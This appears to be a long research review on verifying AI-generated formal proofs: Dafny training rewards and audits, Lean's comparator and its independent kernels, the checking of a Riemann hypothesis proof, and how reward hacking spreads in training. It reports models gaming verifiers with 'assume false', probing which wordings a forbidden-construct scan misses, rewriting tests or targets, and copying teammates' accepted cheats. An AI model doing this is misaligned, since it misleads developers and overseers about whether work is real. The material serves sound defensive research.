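On the hardest problems, the sign of a score can matter more than its size, because the training algorithm rescales the scores within each group, as in the *GAR* experiment. If seven of eight episodes score 0, any positive score puts the eighth √7 ≈ 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and any negative score puts it equally far below. In such a group, a penalty of 0.1 would discourage an assumption as strongly as a penalty of 3.

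The size of a negative score matters when the other episodes also have negative scores. Suppose seven episodes end without a submission and score −1.5. If the eighth adds an assumption, it scores −2 or less and training discourages it, but if it alters the specification, it scores between −1 and 0 and training reinforces the alteration. Ma and colleagues describe −1.5 as lower than the score for any genuine attempt and higher than the score for any dishonest one, but it is not higher than the score for an altered specification. An honest attempt still scores at least as well as an altered specification, because it receives 0 or more even if it proves nothing.

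Keeping only the best submission also weakens the penalties. If a model tries an assumption, fails the audit and then submits a full proof, the episode earns 3. The algorithm gives the same credit to everything the model wrote in an episode, so it reinforces the failed shortcut along with the proof. However, the rule does allow the model to recover from a mistake.

Large penalties caused a different problem in an early version of the training method, which used a value function to predict the reward. The value function learned to predict the penalties, which were easy to recognize from a program's text, better than progress on the proof. The training reward rose, but the model verified fewer of the held-out problems. Ma and colleagues switched to comparing episodes within a group, which doesn't require a value function.

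### Audit failures and what caused them

On DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit at the start of training, depending on the size of the model. The rate fell in every run, to near zero for the 35B model. On SWE-Proof code generation, it ended at 0.4%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model stopped trying these workarounds once they no longer earned reward.

They describe the starting figure as the rate at which an untrained model rewrites a contract it was told not to touch. Their own examples suggest this description is too harsh. In one, the model had to annotate a method that collects the even numbers in an array. Its first submission left the contract intact but failed the audit because it changed the executable code, replacing the `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop.

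The model's third submission in the same episode was almost empty. Dafny reported success because there was nothing to prove, but the audit failed the submission because the specification was missing, and the score was −0.6. This was probably a slip, since the model had just been reasoning sensibly about which invariant it needed. On the next turn, the model restored the program, added the invariant and scored 3.

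In another episode, some of the model's reasoning ended up inside the submitted file, so Dafny could not parse it, and this also counted as an audit failure. Part of the decline may therefore come from the model learning to return a complete, unaltered file rather than learning to cheat less. The audit is useful either way, since a harness that relied on Dafny's verdict could have given the empty file the full bonus.

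### A contract that no program can satisfy

A clearer case of a deliberate shortcut comes from a DafnyBench file that looks like a student's homework. One of its methods, `q`, takes natural numbers x and y, with y greater than x + 2, and must return a natural number whose square lies strictly between them. For 3 and 6 it can return 2, but for 4 and 8 no such number exists. Another method, `strange`, has no inputs or outputs, and its postcondition is that 1 equals 2.

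After 20 training steps, the 35B model found that `q` could not meet its contract. It gave `q` a body containing `assume false` and made `strange` call `q` with 4 and 8. Dafny accepted both methods because the false assumption implies the postcondition of `q`, and that impossible postcondition implies that 1 equals 2.

Dafny reported every obligation as proved, so Ω was 1, and without the audit the program would have scored 3. The proof check found the assumption. The comparison with the task also failed because the model had left out another method, `test0`. The score was therefore 1 − 1 − 3 = −3.

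The model openly explained in a program comment that `q` could not be implemented for all inputs and that it used the assumption "to acknowledge this limitation". But the scan ignores comments, and the score has no category for reporting a faulty task.

On the next turn, the model considered whether a different wording would pass. It noted that the list of forbidden constructs included `assume false` but did not explicitly mention a plain `assume`, and it drafted a version with `assume x < z*z < y`. It then noted that such an assumption is generally considered unsound and kept looking for alternatives. It reached the length limit after 559 lines of reasoning without submitting anything.

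The episode therefore doesn't show whether the scan would have caught the new wording. It should have, since the first family on the list covers unchecked assumptions in general. DafnyBench's original rule, which mentioned only `assume false`, would have missed it. The episode also shows that a model given a list of forbidden phrases may treat anything not on the list as allowed. Ma and colleagues cite this turn as their reason for setting the penalty well below the score for not submitting. The audit examines only the submitted program, because penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions.

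The model also missed an easier way to pass. In the task, `q` had no body and no placeholder for one, so the model did not need to write it. Dafny trusts the contract of a method without a body, so `strange` would have verified once it called `q(4, 8)`. The audit would probably have allowed this, because the task's author had left out the body. If the model had left the rest of the file intact, that answer would probably have scored 3 for "proving" that 1 equals 2. The audit stops a model from adding assumptions but cannot repair a contradiction already in the task.

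Dafny's proof coverage could find such tasks before training. Dafny's *proof dependencies* (2023) presents `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, an option that warns about vacuous proofs like the one after the call to `q(4, 8)`. Running it on the reference solutions should flag `strange`, and someone could then remove the file.

### The results

The 35B model improved on both tasks and both benchmarks:

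| Task | Before training | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code generation | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| DafnyBench, annotation repair | 67.4% | 76.7% |
| SWE-Proof, code generation | 56.3% | 100% |
| SWE-Proof, annotation repair | 3.1% | 68.8% |

These percentages are the shares of held-out problems on which the final submission passed both the verifier and the audit. In the same setup, the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 solved 97.6% of the code generation problems from DafnyBench and 97.3% of those from SWE-Proof. It solved 95.4% of the DafnyBench annotation repair problems, far more than the trained model.

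A *proof specialist* helped the trained model with code generation. The specialist was a frozen version of the same model that had trained only on annotation repair. The harness scored each submission as written, then again after the specialist had rewritten its annotations, and kept the better score. Both the original and the rewritten submission had to pass the audit. Without the specialist, the best results were 88.7% on DafnyBench and 87.5% on SWE-Proof.

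For each run, the researchers reported the checkpoint that scored best on the held-out problems, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. The SWE-Proof figures also do not fit the 109 held-out problems in the code generation set. Solving 61 would give 56.0% and solving 62 would give 56.9%, but the reported figure is 56.3%. That matches 54 out of 96, so the evaluation may have left out some problems. Neither issue is large enough to explain the improvement.

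### What 100% on SWE-Proof means

A verified SWE-Proof program is a formal model of a bug fix, not the fix itself. Ma, Mikek and colleagues used an AI agent to write a specification of the corrected behavior and a small program that meets it. Axioms describe the functions that the fix calls but does not change. The researchers tested these axioms by running the real functions on many inputs.

They also looked for weak specifications. The program with the original bug had to fail verification, as did most versions with one small change. Other AI agents then tried to write incorrect programs that would verify. Ma, Mikek and colleagues note that these checks cannot guarantee that a specification matches what people meant by an informal bug report.

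One held-out problem concerns a tool that should leave a database alone if renaming a model does not change the name of its table. The specification requires the list of database operations to be empty if the table name stays the same and nonempty if it changes. The trained language model wrote a reasonable program, but a program that returned a single meaningless operation whenever the name changed would also have verified. According to a comment in the specification, the exact operations were left open on purpose because the bug concerned only whether there should be any.

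In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues had the model submit a patch to the project's code along with the verified program. The harness ran the project's own tests, which the model could not see. The share of held-out issues whose patches passed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. In the last evaluation, 87.2% of the formal programs verified, so in at least 16 of the 109 episodes the program verified but the patch failed the tests. No submission in this experiment failed the proof check, so added assumptions do not explain the difference.

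### The missing comparison

The same audit determines which programs are rewarded during training and which count as successes afterwards. If the model had found a construct that the scan does not cover, programs using it would have earned the full reward and been counted in the 93.5%. They would also have passed the audit, so the fall in audit failures could not reveal them. None of the nine printed episodes contains such a case, but the run had thousands. A second tool would provide a better check. For DafnyBench, the researchers could run `dafny audit` on the final programs and look for assumptions or missing bodies that were not in the tasks.

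Ma and colleagues compared their reward with a simpler one that gave 1 to a verified program and 0 to anything else. On DafnyBench code generation, the simpler reward reached 71.0% and theirs reached 93.5%. On annotation repair, the results were 75.2% and 76.7%, a difference of two problems out of 129. Partial credit therefore seems to help a lot when the model has to write the program as well as the proof.

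The comparison doesn't measure the value of the audit, though, because the simpler reward also required the proof to be sound. A program with an added assumption earned 0 under one reward and a negative score under the other, so neither run rewarded cheating. Ma and colleagues do not report a run in which the harness relied on the verifier alone. Such a run might resemble the training of Meituan's Lean prover, which used a weak check and produced mostly proofs that failed a stricter one. That prover was 16 times as large as the biggest model here and worked in a different language, so its results may not carry over to Dafny.

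## Lean's comparator and the check of the Riemann hypothesis proof

Most of the audits described so far search a submission for forbidden constructs, so they can miss a trick that nobody has listed. Lean proofs end up as terms that other programs can recheck, so a judge can instead ignore how the author wrote the file and check only what the finished theorem states, which axioms it depends on and whether a kernel accepts it. Lean's developers built comparator to do this. In November 2026, people used it, among other tools, to check a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

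### A proposal for a better checker

Days after Lean's users traced DeepSeek's false proofs to a fault in Lean, Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave an example of how little it takes to mislead the official tools. With different numbers, it looks like this:

```lean
local instance plusIsTimes : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 2 + 3 = 6 := by rfl
```

The first line makes Lean interpret `+` between natural numbers as multiplication. The theorem therefore means 2 × 3 = 6, which is true, and the kernel accepts it. `#print axioms` lists no unusual axioms, and the commands that display the theorem still print `2 + 3 = 6`.

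Rute proposed an official tool that would check the proof term in a trusted kernel, identify the axioms it uses and compare the theorem with a reference statement written independently of the solution. In the reference version of `foo`, `+` would mean addition, so the submitted theorem would not match it.

He also wanted the tool to avoid `#print axioms`, which he regarded as user-interface code. The command had given misleading output before. Thomas Zhu explained in the thread that in Lean 4.19.0 it could miss an axiom if an earlier error had kept a declaration from reaching the kernel. Mario Carneiro thought people should not be discouraged from using the underlying search, which is correct as long as the kernel has accepted everything it searches. A tool can satisfy both by running the kernel itself instead of relying on what Lean prints.

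Carneiro disliked posing tasks with `sorry` and suggested naming the claim in a definition, with `RiemannHypothesis` as his example. A solver would then prove a theorem whose type is `RiemannHypothesis`. Rute objected that people rarely pose training problems or student exercises this way. The proof released 18 months later took the form Carneiro suggested.

### What lean4checker and SafeVerify check

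The lean4checker tool replays stored declarations through the kernel, so it catches unchecked additions and proofs from a file that used Lean's debugging option to turn the kernel off. But it does not check whether the file proves what the author was supposed to prove, so it accepts `foo` and, as Carneiro pointed out, would accept an empty file.

SafeVerify, which GasStationManager wrote for judging submitted proofs, fills this gap. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies the submission and a target file with `sorry` in place of the proofs. SafeVerify replays both files through the kernel, compares the theorems and allows only the three standard axioms. Carneiro looked over the code and found one weakness: it trusted any other files the submission imported. GasStationManager had accepted this because his own users submit single files.

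Both tools load `.olean` files directly into memory, and Lean assumes their contents are well formed. In January 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that broke this assumption. It passed both tools, but not comparator. GasStationManager updated SafeVerify within hours to reject it.

### How comparator judges a solution

The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, originally built comparator for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of competitions for AI systems. For the earlier theorem about squares, the person setting the task would write a *challenge* file containing the definition of `Square` and the theorem `task` with `sorry` as its proof.

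The solver returns a *solution* file with the same theorem and a proof. A configuration file lists the theorems to check, here only `task`, and the permitted axioms, normally the standard three. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool then takes these steps:

1. It compiles the challenge. The user must trust this file and everything it imports, because it is the only protection against a solver who substitutes an easier task. The user also must not have compiled the solution beforehand, since a program inside it could have edited the challenge.
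2. It compiles the solution in a sandbox, which restricts what the process can change on the computer. This prevents a program in the solution from tampering with the challenge or with Lean.
3. A separate program, lean4export, writes the compiled declarations out in a simple format, again in a sandbox. Comparator reads this export and never loads the `.olean` files, so malformed files like Hanson's do not reach it.
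4. It compares each listed theorem's statement with the challenge, together with every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly. This blocks restated theorems, altered definitions and changed notation.
5. It finds the axioms behind each listed theorem and rejects any that the user has not permitted. This blocks `sorry`, added axioms and `native_decide`.
6. It sends the solution's declarations through the kernel again, which blocks theorems that entered the environment unchecked. Running a second kernel also protects against faults in the first.

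The fourth step catches changes that a comparison of the text cannot. If a solver changes `k * k` to `4 * k` in the definition of `Square`, comparator follows the name `Square` from `task` to its definition and finds the difference. In Rute's example, it would find that `+` means multiplication in the solution and addition in the challenge.

In the discussion that Rute (2025) started with *FRO's new verifier*, Henrik Böving, who developed comparator, told Joseph Myers that the comparison is syntactic, so equivalent statements that are written differently will not match. An honest solver may occasionally have to adjust a statement, but this is a small inconvenience compared with the benefit of a rule that leaves no room for interpretation.

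Comparator offers less protection when the solver has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Its documentation gives this example of a challenge that asks whether a conjecture is true:

```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The intended answer is `True` or `False`. A solver could instead define `ChallengeSolution` as `RiemannHypothesis` and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Comparator cannot reject this because it has no reference definition to compare with, so someone has to read the answer.

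Comparator may also be too slow for use in training. It rechecks all of Mathlib each time, and Böving measured 20 seconds on one processor core for a solution to an Erdős problem. That is fast enough to judge a final result, but he guessed that training would need a verdict in about a second. Jannis Limperg pointed out that expensive GPUs sit idle while a harness checks proofs. One shortcut is to treat theorems from a trusted library as permitted axioms, so that the kernel can skip their proofs. Böving did not want the official tool to have a weaker mode, because "it passed comparator" could then mean different things.

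In May, Rute proposed a sensible compromise, running a fast check on every attempt and the full check from time to time. If the full check rejects a proof that the fast one accepted, either the fast check has a bug or the model has found an exploit.

### Does comparator catch the `apply?` proofs?

Comparator's documentation indicates that it addresses the `apply?` fault, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues say in their benchmark audit that it does not. DeepSeek's harness accepted the false proofs because Lean had dropped the theorems without printing an error. Comparator looks for each listed theorem among the exported declarations instead of relying on the absence of an error, so it would not find a theorem that never entered the environment.

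Before comparator's release, Rute asked Böving about this kind of fault. Böving answered that the tool works from the solution's compiled output, so "if something is not in there we also don't believe it". In later Lean versions, where the theorem does enter the environment, comparator would reject it at the axiom check because it depends on `sorryAx`.

The audit is therefore wrong if it means that comparator would accept these proofs. It is right in a narrower sense, because comparator does not fix Lean itself, and someone who reads only the messages from Lean 4.9.0 will still see nothing wrong. Comparator also checks only the theorems listed in its configuration file, so a theorem that the user forgot to list goes unchecked.

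### Faults in the kernel

If every kernel that comparator runs accepts a false proof, comparator will too. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that for many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean. Then, in 2026, AI models became good at finding them.

On July 22, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the fault could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, but only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was safe because it runs the solution's programs separately from the kernel.

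The fault behind Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, published three days later, was more serious. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that people could exploit it even when using comparator. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that a type in Lean can have a parameter that none of its constructors mention. When the kernel processed a nested type with such a parameter, the parameter disappeared before the kernel checked it, so it could contain an invalid expression. Lean's elaborator does check the parameter, but a program in the file can bypass the elaborator and send a declaration directly to the kernel.

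Some people suggested restricting such programs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, rejected the idea because an attacker could also write `.olean` files directly. In his view, the kernel must reject bad declarations wherever they come from. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, and they fixed several more mistakes it found.

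People also began to worry that an AI agent might look for a kernel bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner calls this theoretical and has never seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless told to. DeepSeek's 7B model may be a counterexample if it learned the `apply?` trick rather than hitting on it by chance, but the trick relied on a fault outside the kernel.

### The case for a second kernel

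Kumar's proof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. Lawrence Paulson created Isabelle, a proof assistant in which only the kernel's functions can create a theorem, so the system does not need to store proofs for rechecking. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

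De Moura replies that Kumar's proof needed two unrelated bugs. Nanoda inspected the expression that the official kernel skipped, but accepted it because of a bug of its own that Bailey had already fixed. Users who rely on a second kernel therefore have to keep both up to date. Nanoda caught all the further mistakes that Selsam's search found. This is close to the evidence that Paulson said was missing, although the examples came from a deliberate search, not from a false proof that someone had tried to pass off as real.

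Another advantage of stored proofs is that a checker can run in a different process or on a different computer, where the author's code cannot reach it. That is why Hulin's bug did not affect comparator.

The number of kernels matters less than how different they are. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 besides the official kernel. The checker follows the official kernel closely, so it had the same nested-type bug. Carneiro is working on a proof that lean4lean is correct, and de Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the bug when he reached nested types.

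A newer kernel, con-leche, already has such a proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. If set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept a proof of `False`. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker and flaws in Lean's logic, but not bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages in the same way to make both kernels accept an invalid proof.

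Lean now comes with all of these kernels. The option `--paranoid` runs them together with two builds of the official kernel, the second of which stops if it detects corrupted memory. Each proof therefore gets six checks, but from only about three separate designs, because con-ron is a translation, lean4lean is partly a translation, and the two official builds share their code.

### Checking 17 million lines

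On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

They applied four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. The formal statement must be right, the code must compile, it must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid. Compiling can be difficult for projects this large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores.

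Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge's theorem uses, which is part of Mathlib. The release also contains four related theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions similar to the zeta function. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results for all five on the day of the release:

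| Check | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | No errors | Code that does not build |
| Compare Mathlib's compiled files with the official copies | All 8,322 identical | A doctored library |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only the standard three | Gaps, added axioms and compiled evaluation |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | No rejections | Theorems added without a check |
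| Compare the statements, using con-leche | All five match | A changed theorem or definition |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads | A fault in the official kernel alone |
| Check the exported proof with con-leche | Accepted after 3 minutes on 64 threads | A programming mistake in the other kernels |
| Check the compiled files with lean4lean | Accepted, after a higher step limit for five files | A mistake that lean4lean does not share |

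Comparator had also confirmed the statements and axioms by then, but its kernel runs were still going because the official kernel uses only one thread. The communities' certificate from the next day reports that comparator had confirmed the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and that the official kernel had accepted the exported proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file.

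The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one of its types. A harness that recorded only acceptance and rejection would have counted this as a failed proof. A newer version of con-leche supported the type.

The project used Lean 4.33.1, which contains the faulty string function that Trail of Bits exploited in its short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault couldn't have helped prove any of the five theorems here, because none of them depends on an axiom introduced by compiled evaluation.

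Claude was involved in the checking as well as the proof. It had written con-leche, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code. But the conclusion does not depend on Claude's honesty, because other people wrote nanoda and lean4lean, and Sutherland published the exported proof and his logs so anyone could repeat the checks.

### Reading the statement

None of these programs can tell whether the theorem is really the Riemann hypothesis. People have to read the statement, and for some results this is a large task. According to Buzzard's post, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups in a recent AI-written proof depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The Riemann hypothesis is much easier because Mathlib already defines everything it needs. With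 its conditions slightly rearranged, Mathlib's statement is:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
    (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Lean statement of the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even integers are the "trivial" zeros, which the usual hypothesis also excludes. The zeta function is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean assigns it a value there, as it does for division by zero. The condition s ≠ 1 ensures that this artificial value doesn't affect whether the statement is true.

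The name `riemannZeta` must also refer to the actual Riemann zeta function. If a library defined it as the constant 1, it would never be zero, and the theorem would be true but say nothing about the Riemann hypothesis. To rule this out, the community wrote a short file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, then used comparator and con-leche to compare it with Alpöge's theorem. Reviewers could then skip the 17 million lines and focus on this file and Mathlib's definitions, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.

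The theorems about Dirichlet L-functions needed more care. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* notes that three of their statements come from the release itself, not from Mathlib, and explains why two of them need a strict inequality. The simplest example of the problem keeps only the odd terms of the zeta function:

L(s) = 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 2⁻ˢ) ζ(s).

The first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at s = 0 and at infinitely many other points, all with real part 0. A statement that every zero has real part 1/2 would be false if it included these points. The strict inequality excludes them by requiring the real part of s to be greater than 0.

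A condition that excludes too few numbers would be harmless, because the resulting statement would be false and nobody could give a valid proof of it. A condition that excludes too many is more dangerous. If the statement of the Riemann hypothesis covered only numbers with real part greater than 1, where the zeta function has no zeros, it would be easy to prove. Reviewers therefore need to pay most attention to anything that weakens the theorem.

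### Rubinstein's checks and the shorter proof

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Michael Rubinstein, also using Claude Code, compiled every file in the archive that Alpöge had published, listed the axioms, replayed the files through Lean's kernel and ran nanoda on the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind the five theorems. Everything passed. He also had the source files scanned for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and published an explanation of each formal statement. These checks mostly repeated Sutherland's, but on different computers and from a fresh compilation.

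On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version they had rewritten with Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, or in 300,000 lines in an edition meant for reading. The rewrite reworks the original argument, so it is not an independent proof, but it was small enough for Rubinstein to run comparator with all six kernels in five hours. All six accepted it, including the con-leche and con-ron versions supplied with Lean.

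His cluster did not allow comparator's sandbox, so he ran the tool without it. A malicious program in the proof could have interfered with the result. Sutherland's runs of the shorter proof used the sandbox and gave the same result, which removes most of this concern.

People are taking longer to understand the proof. By November 22, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, but it still depends on 13 hypotheses it does not prove. For now, readers have to take those from the Lean code. The Lean proof itself does not have these gaps.

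### What remains trusted

According to the Lean manual, a comparator check still assumes that the challenge states what people think it states, that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work, and that the kernels do not all share a fault. For the Riemann hypothesis, the evidence for each assumption is unusually good, but the kind of evidence differs.

Experts had vetted the statement before the proof existed, which is better than reviewing it after people know that a proof depends on it. For the logic, con-leche's correctness proof reduces the question of whether the checker is sound to whether set theory is consistent. This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked that correctness proof. But for a fault in the official kernel to let an invalid proof of the Riemann hypothesis pass, the fault would also have to have hidden a mistake in con-leche, and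 nanoda would have to accept the same invalid step.

Isolation matters because compiling a Lean file can run any program its author has put in it. Comparator's documentation warns that its sandbox depends on the operating system and the hardware, and the recommended command works around a known weakness in the sandbox. The exported proof is safer because it contains only data. A malicious program that had taken over the computer producing the export could not have made a false proof valid, because the kernels on other computers would still have had to accept every step and match the result to the trusted statement.

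A hardware fault could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance. The communities' certificate is based on runs by many people, using kernels written in different programming languages, so random errors would have had to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly.

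## What wrongly accepted proofs do to a model in training

A harness's rare mistakes can multiply in training, because the proofs it accepts influence what the next version of the model writes. Outside training, a rare mistake does little harm. If a harness wrongly accepted a finished proof, people would believe one false theorem. If it wrongly accepted 1% of a model's attempts in an evaluation, the model's success rate per attempt would look about one percentage point too high.

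### Three rounds of filtering

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs use a trick that the harness always accepts. The rest are honest attempts, and a tenth of those succeed. Out of 1,000 outputs, the harness accepts 10 tricks and 99 real proofs, so tricks make up 10 of the 109 accepted proofs, or about 9%.

The developers then train a new model to imitate the accepted proofs and repeat the process, much as DeepSeek did over several rounds for its prover. Suppose each new model uses the trick exactly as often as the proofs it imitated did, and its honest attempts still succeed a tenth of the time:

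| | Outputs that use the trick | Outputs the harness accepts | Outputs that are real proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.0% | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| After one round | 9.2% | 18.3% | 9.1% |
| After two rounds | 50.3% | 55.2% | 5.0% |
| After three rounds | 91.0% | 91.9% | 0.9% |

Developers who watched only the acceptance rate would see it rise from 11% to 92% and miss that the model had lost most of its ability to produce real proofs.

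The pattern is easier to see in the odds, meaning the number of tricks for each honest attempt. Let a be the probability that the harness accepts the trick, and h the probability that an honest attempt succeeds. Each round multiplies the odds by a/h, so after k rounds

odds after k rounds = (a/h)ᵏ × original odds.

Here a/h is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, so the odds of the trick rise from 1:99 to 10:99, 100:99 and 1,000:99 over three rounds. The trick would make up only 7.5% of outputs after three rounds if honest attempts succeeded half the time, but about 50% after one round if they succeeded 1% of the time.

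This calculation doesn't depend on what the model knows or wants. Selection by the harness and imitation by the next model are enough to spread the trick. But some model has to produce the trick before selection can make it more common.

### What the example leaves out

In real training, the honest attempts should improve too. If their success rate doubled each round, from 10% to 20% and then 40%, the trick's share would reach 56% after three rounds instead of 91%. Developers may also notice the problem and repair the harness, or dilute the tricks by mixing in proofs written by people.

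The example also assumes all problems are equally hard. Suppose instead that honest attempts succeed 20% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half. The average is still 10%, and if the developers keep every accepted proof, tricks still make up 9% of them after the first round. But suppose the developers make 100 attempts at each problem and keep one accepted proof per problem, chosen at random. Nearly all the easier problems then have a proof in the data, and about 5% of those proofs use the trick. About 63% of the harder problems also have one, and all of those proofs use the trick. Keeping one proof per problem seems to make the data more varied, but it raises the trick's share from 9% to 42%.

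Unlike filtering, reinforcement learning also trains the model on rejected attempts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows in a simplified simulation that when runs start with the same share of cheating and the same acceptance rate, cheating may grow early or not at all, depending on what the rejected answers look like.

### Predicting which trick will spread

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested the idea behind this arithmetic by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, using another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers chose 14 of these patterns and calculated each one's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded uses per training step, by multiplying how often the starting model produced the pattern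 by how often the judge accepted it.

The patterns appeared only 19 times in 174,760 answers from the original model, too rarely to spread on their own, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in the fine-tuning data at different rates. The model learned to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in only six of the 12 runs, and the frequency with which the model produced each pattern would have identified it in only two.

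All 12 runs used hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, even high-exposure patterns did not spread. This fits the example, in which the trick grows faster when honest attempts fail more often.

In the main runs, no pattern spread if its exposure was below 1.92 rewarded answers per step, out of 256 answers. A trick that appears in 1% of answers and always passes would have an exposure of 2.56, slightly above this threshold. The threshold is specific to this setup and to runs of 300 steps, so a rarer trick could still spread in a longer run.

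### Cheating in 1% of the training data

Lyu and colleagues planted their patterns on purpose, whereas Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, started from cheating that had entered the training data by accident. Their model must solve a puzzle by combining some numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test that checks the answer, and it returns both. It can therefore pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test.

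The researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, although nobody had told o4-mini to cheat. Because nearly all the answers passed, filtering hardly changed this share.

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the filtered answers, then trained them further with reinforcement learning, using the test to set the reward. The models almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but by the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in over 96% of their answers.

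The best evidence that the 1.2% caused the cheating is a second run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which the researchers removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. However, results varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B barely cheated even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data, while two of the eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone.

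The fine-tuning data also seems to have influenced which trick a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose fine-tuning data included o4-mini's cheats, nearly always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without those examples, changed the target instead. On one puzzle it had to reach 57 but got 175, so it changed the target to 175. Changing the target is much like proving an easier theorem. A harness that kept its own copies of the puzzle and the test would stop both tricks.

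However, a developer who repairs a faulty harness may still have a model that cheats in other ways. After this training, Khalifa and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HumanEval and showed it a few of the tests. Among its programs that passed these tests, 38% cheated, compared with 3% before any of the training. The model also used a different method, writing code that just returned the expected answers.

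Khalifa and colleagues conclude that "No hidden agenda is required", only a loophole and enough training pressure.

### An accepted cheat in a shared record

A cheat can also spread without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass a test and to report any task they could not complete. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled accepted if it had passed the tests and rejected otherwise.

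When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These cheats came from live teammates, so part of the difference could be because some problems were easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore controlled what the record contained in a further experiment with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

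The 44% is probably due to a sentence telling agents that the harness accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with four of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence. Correcting the record afterward helped only partly, as 68% of agents still copied the cheat when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

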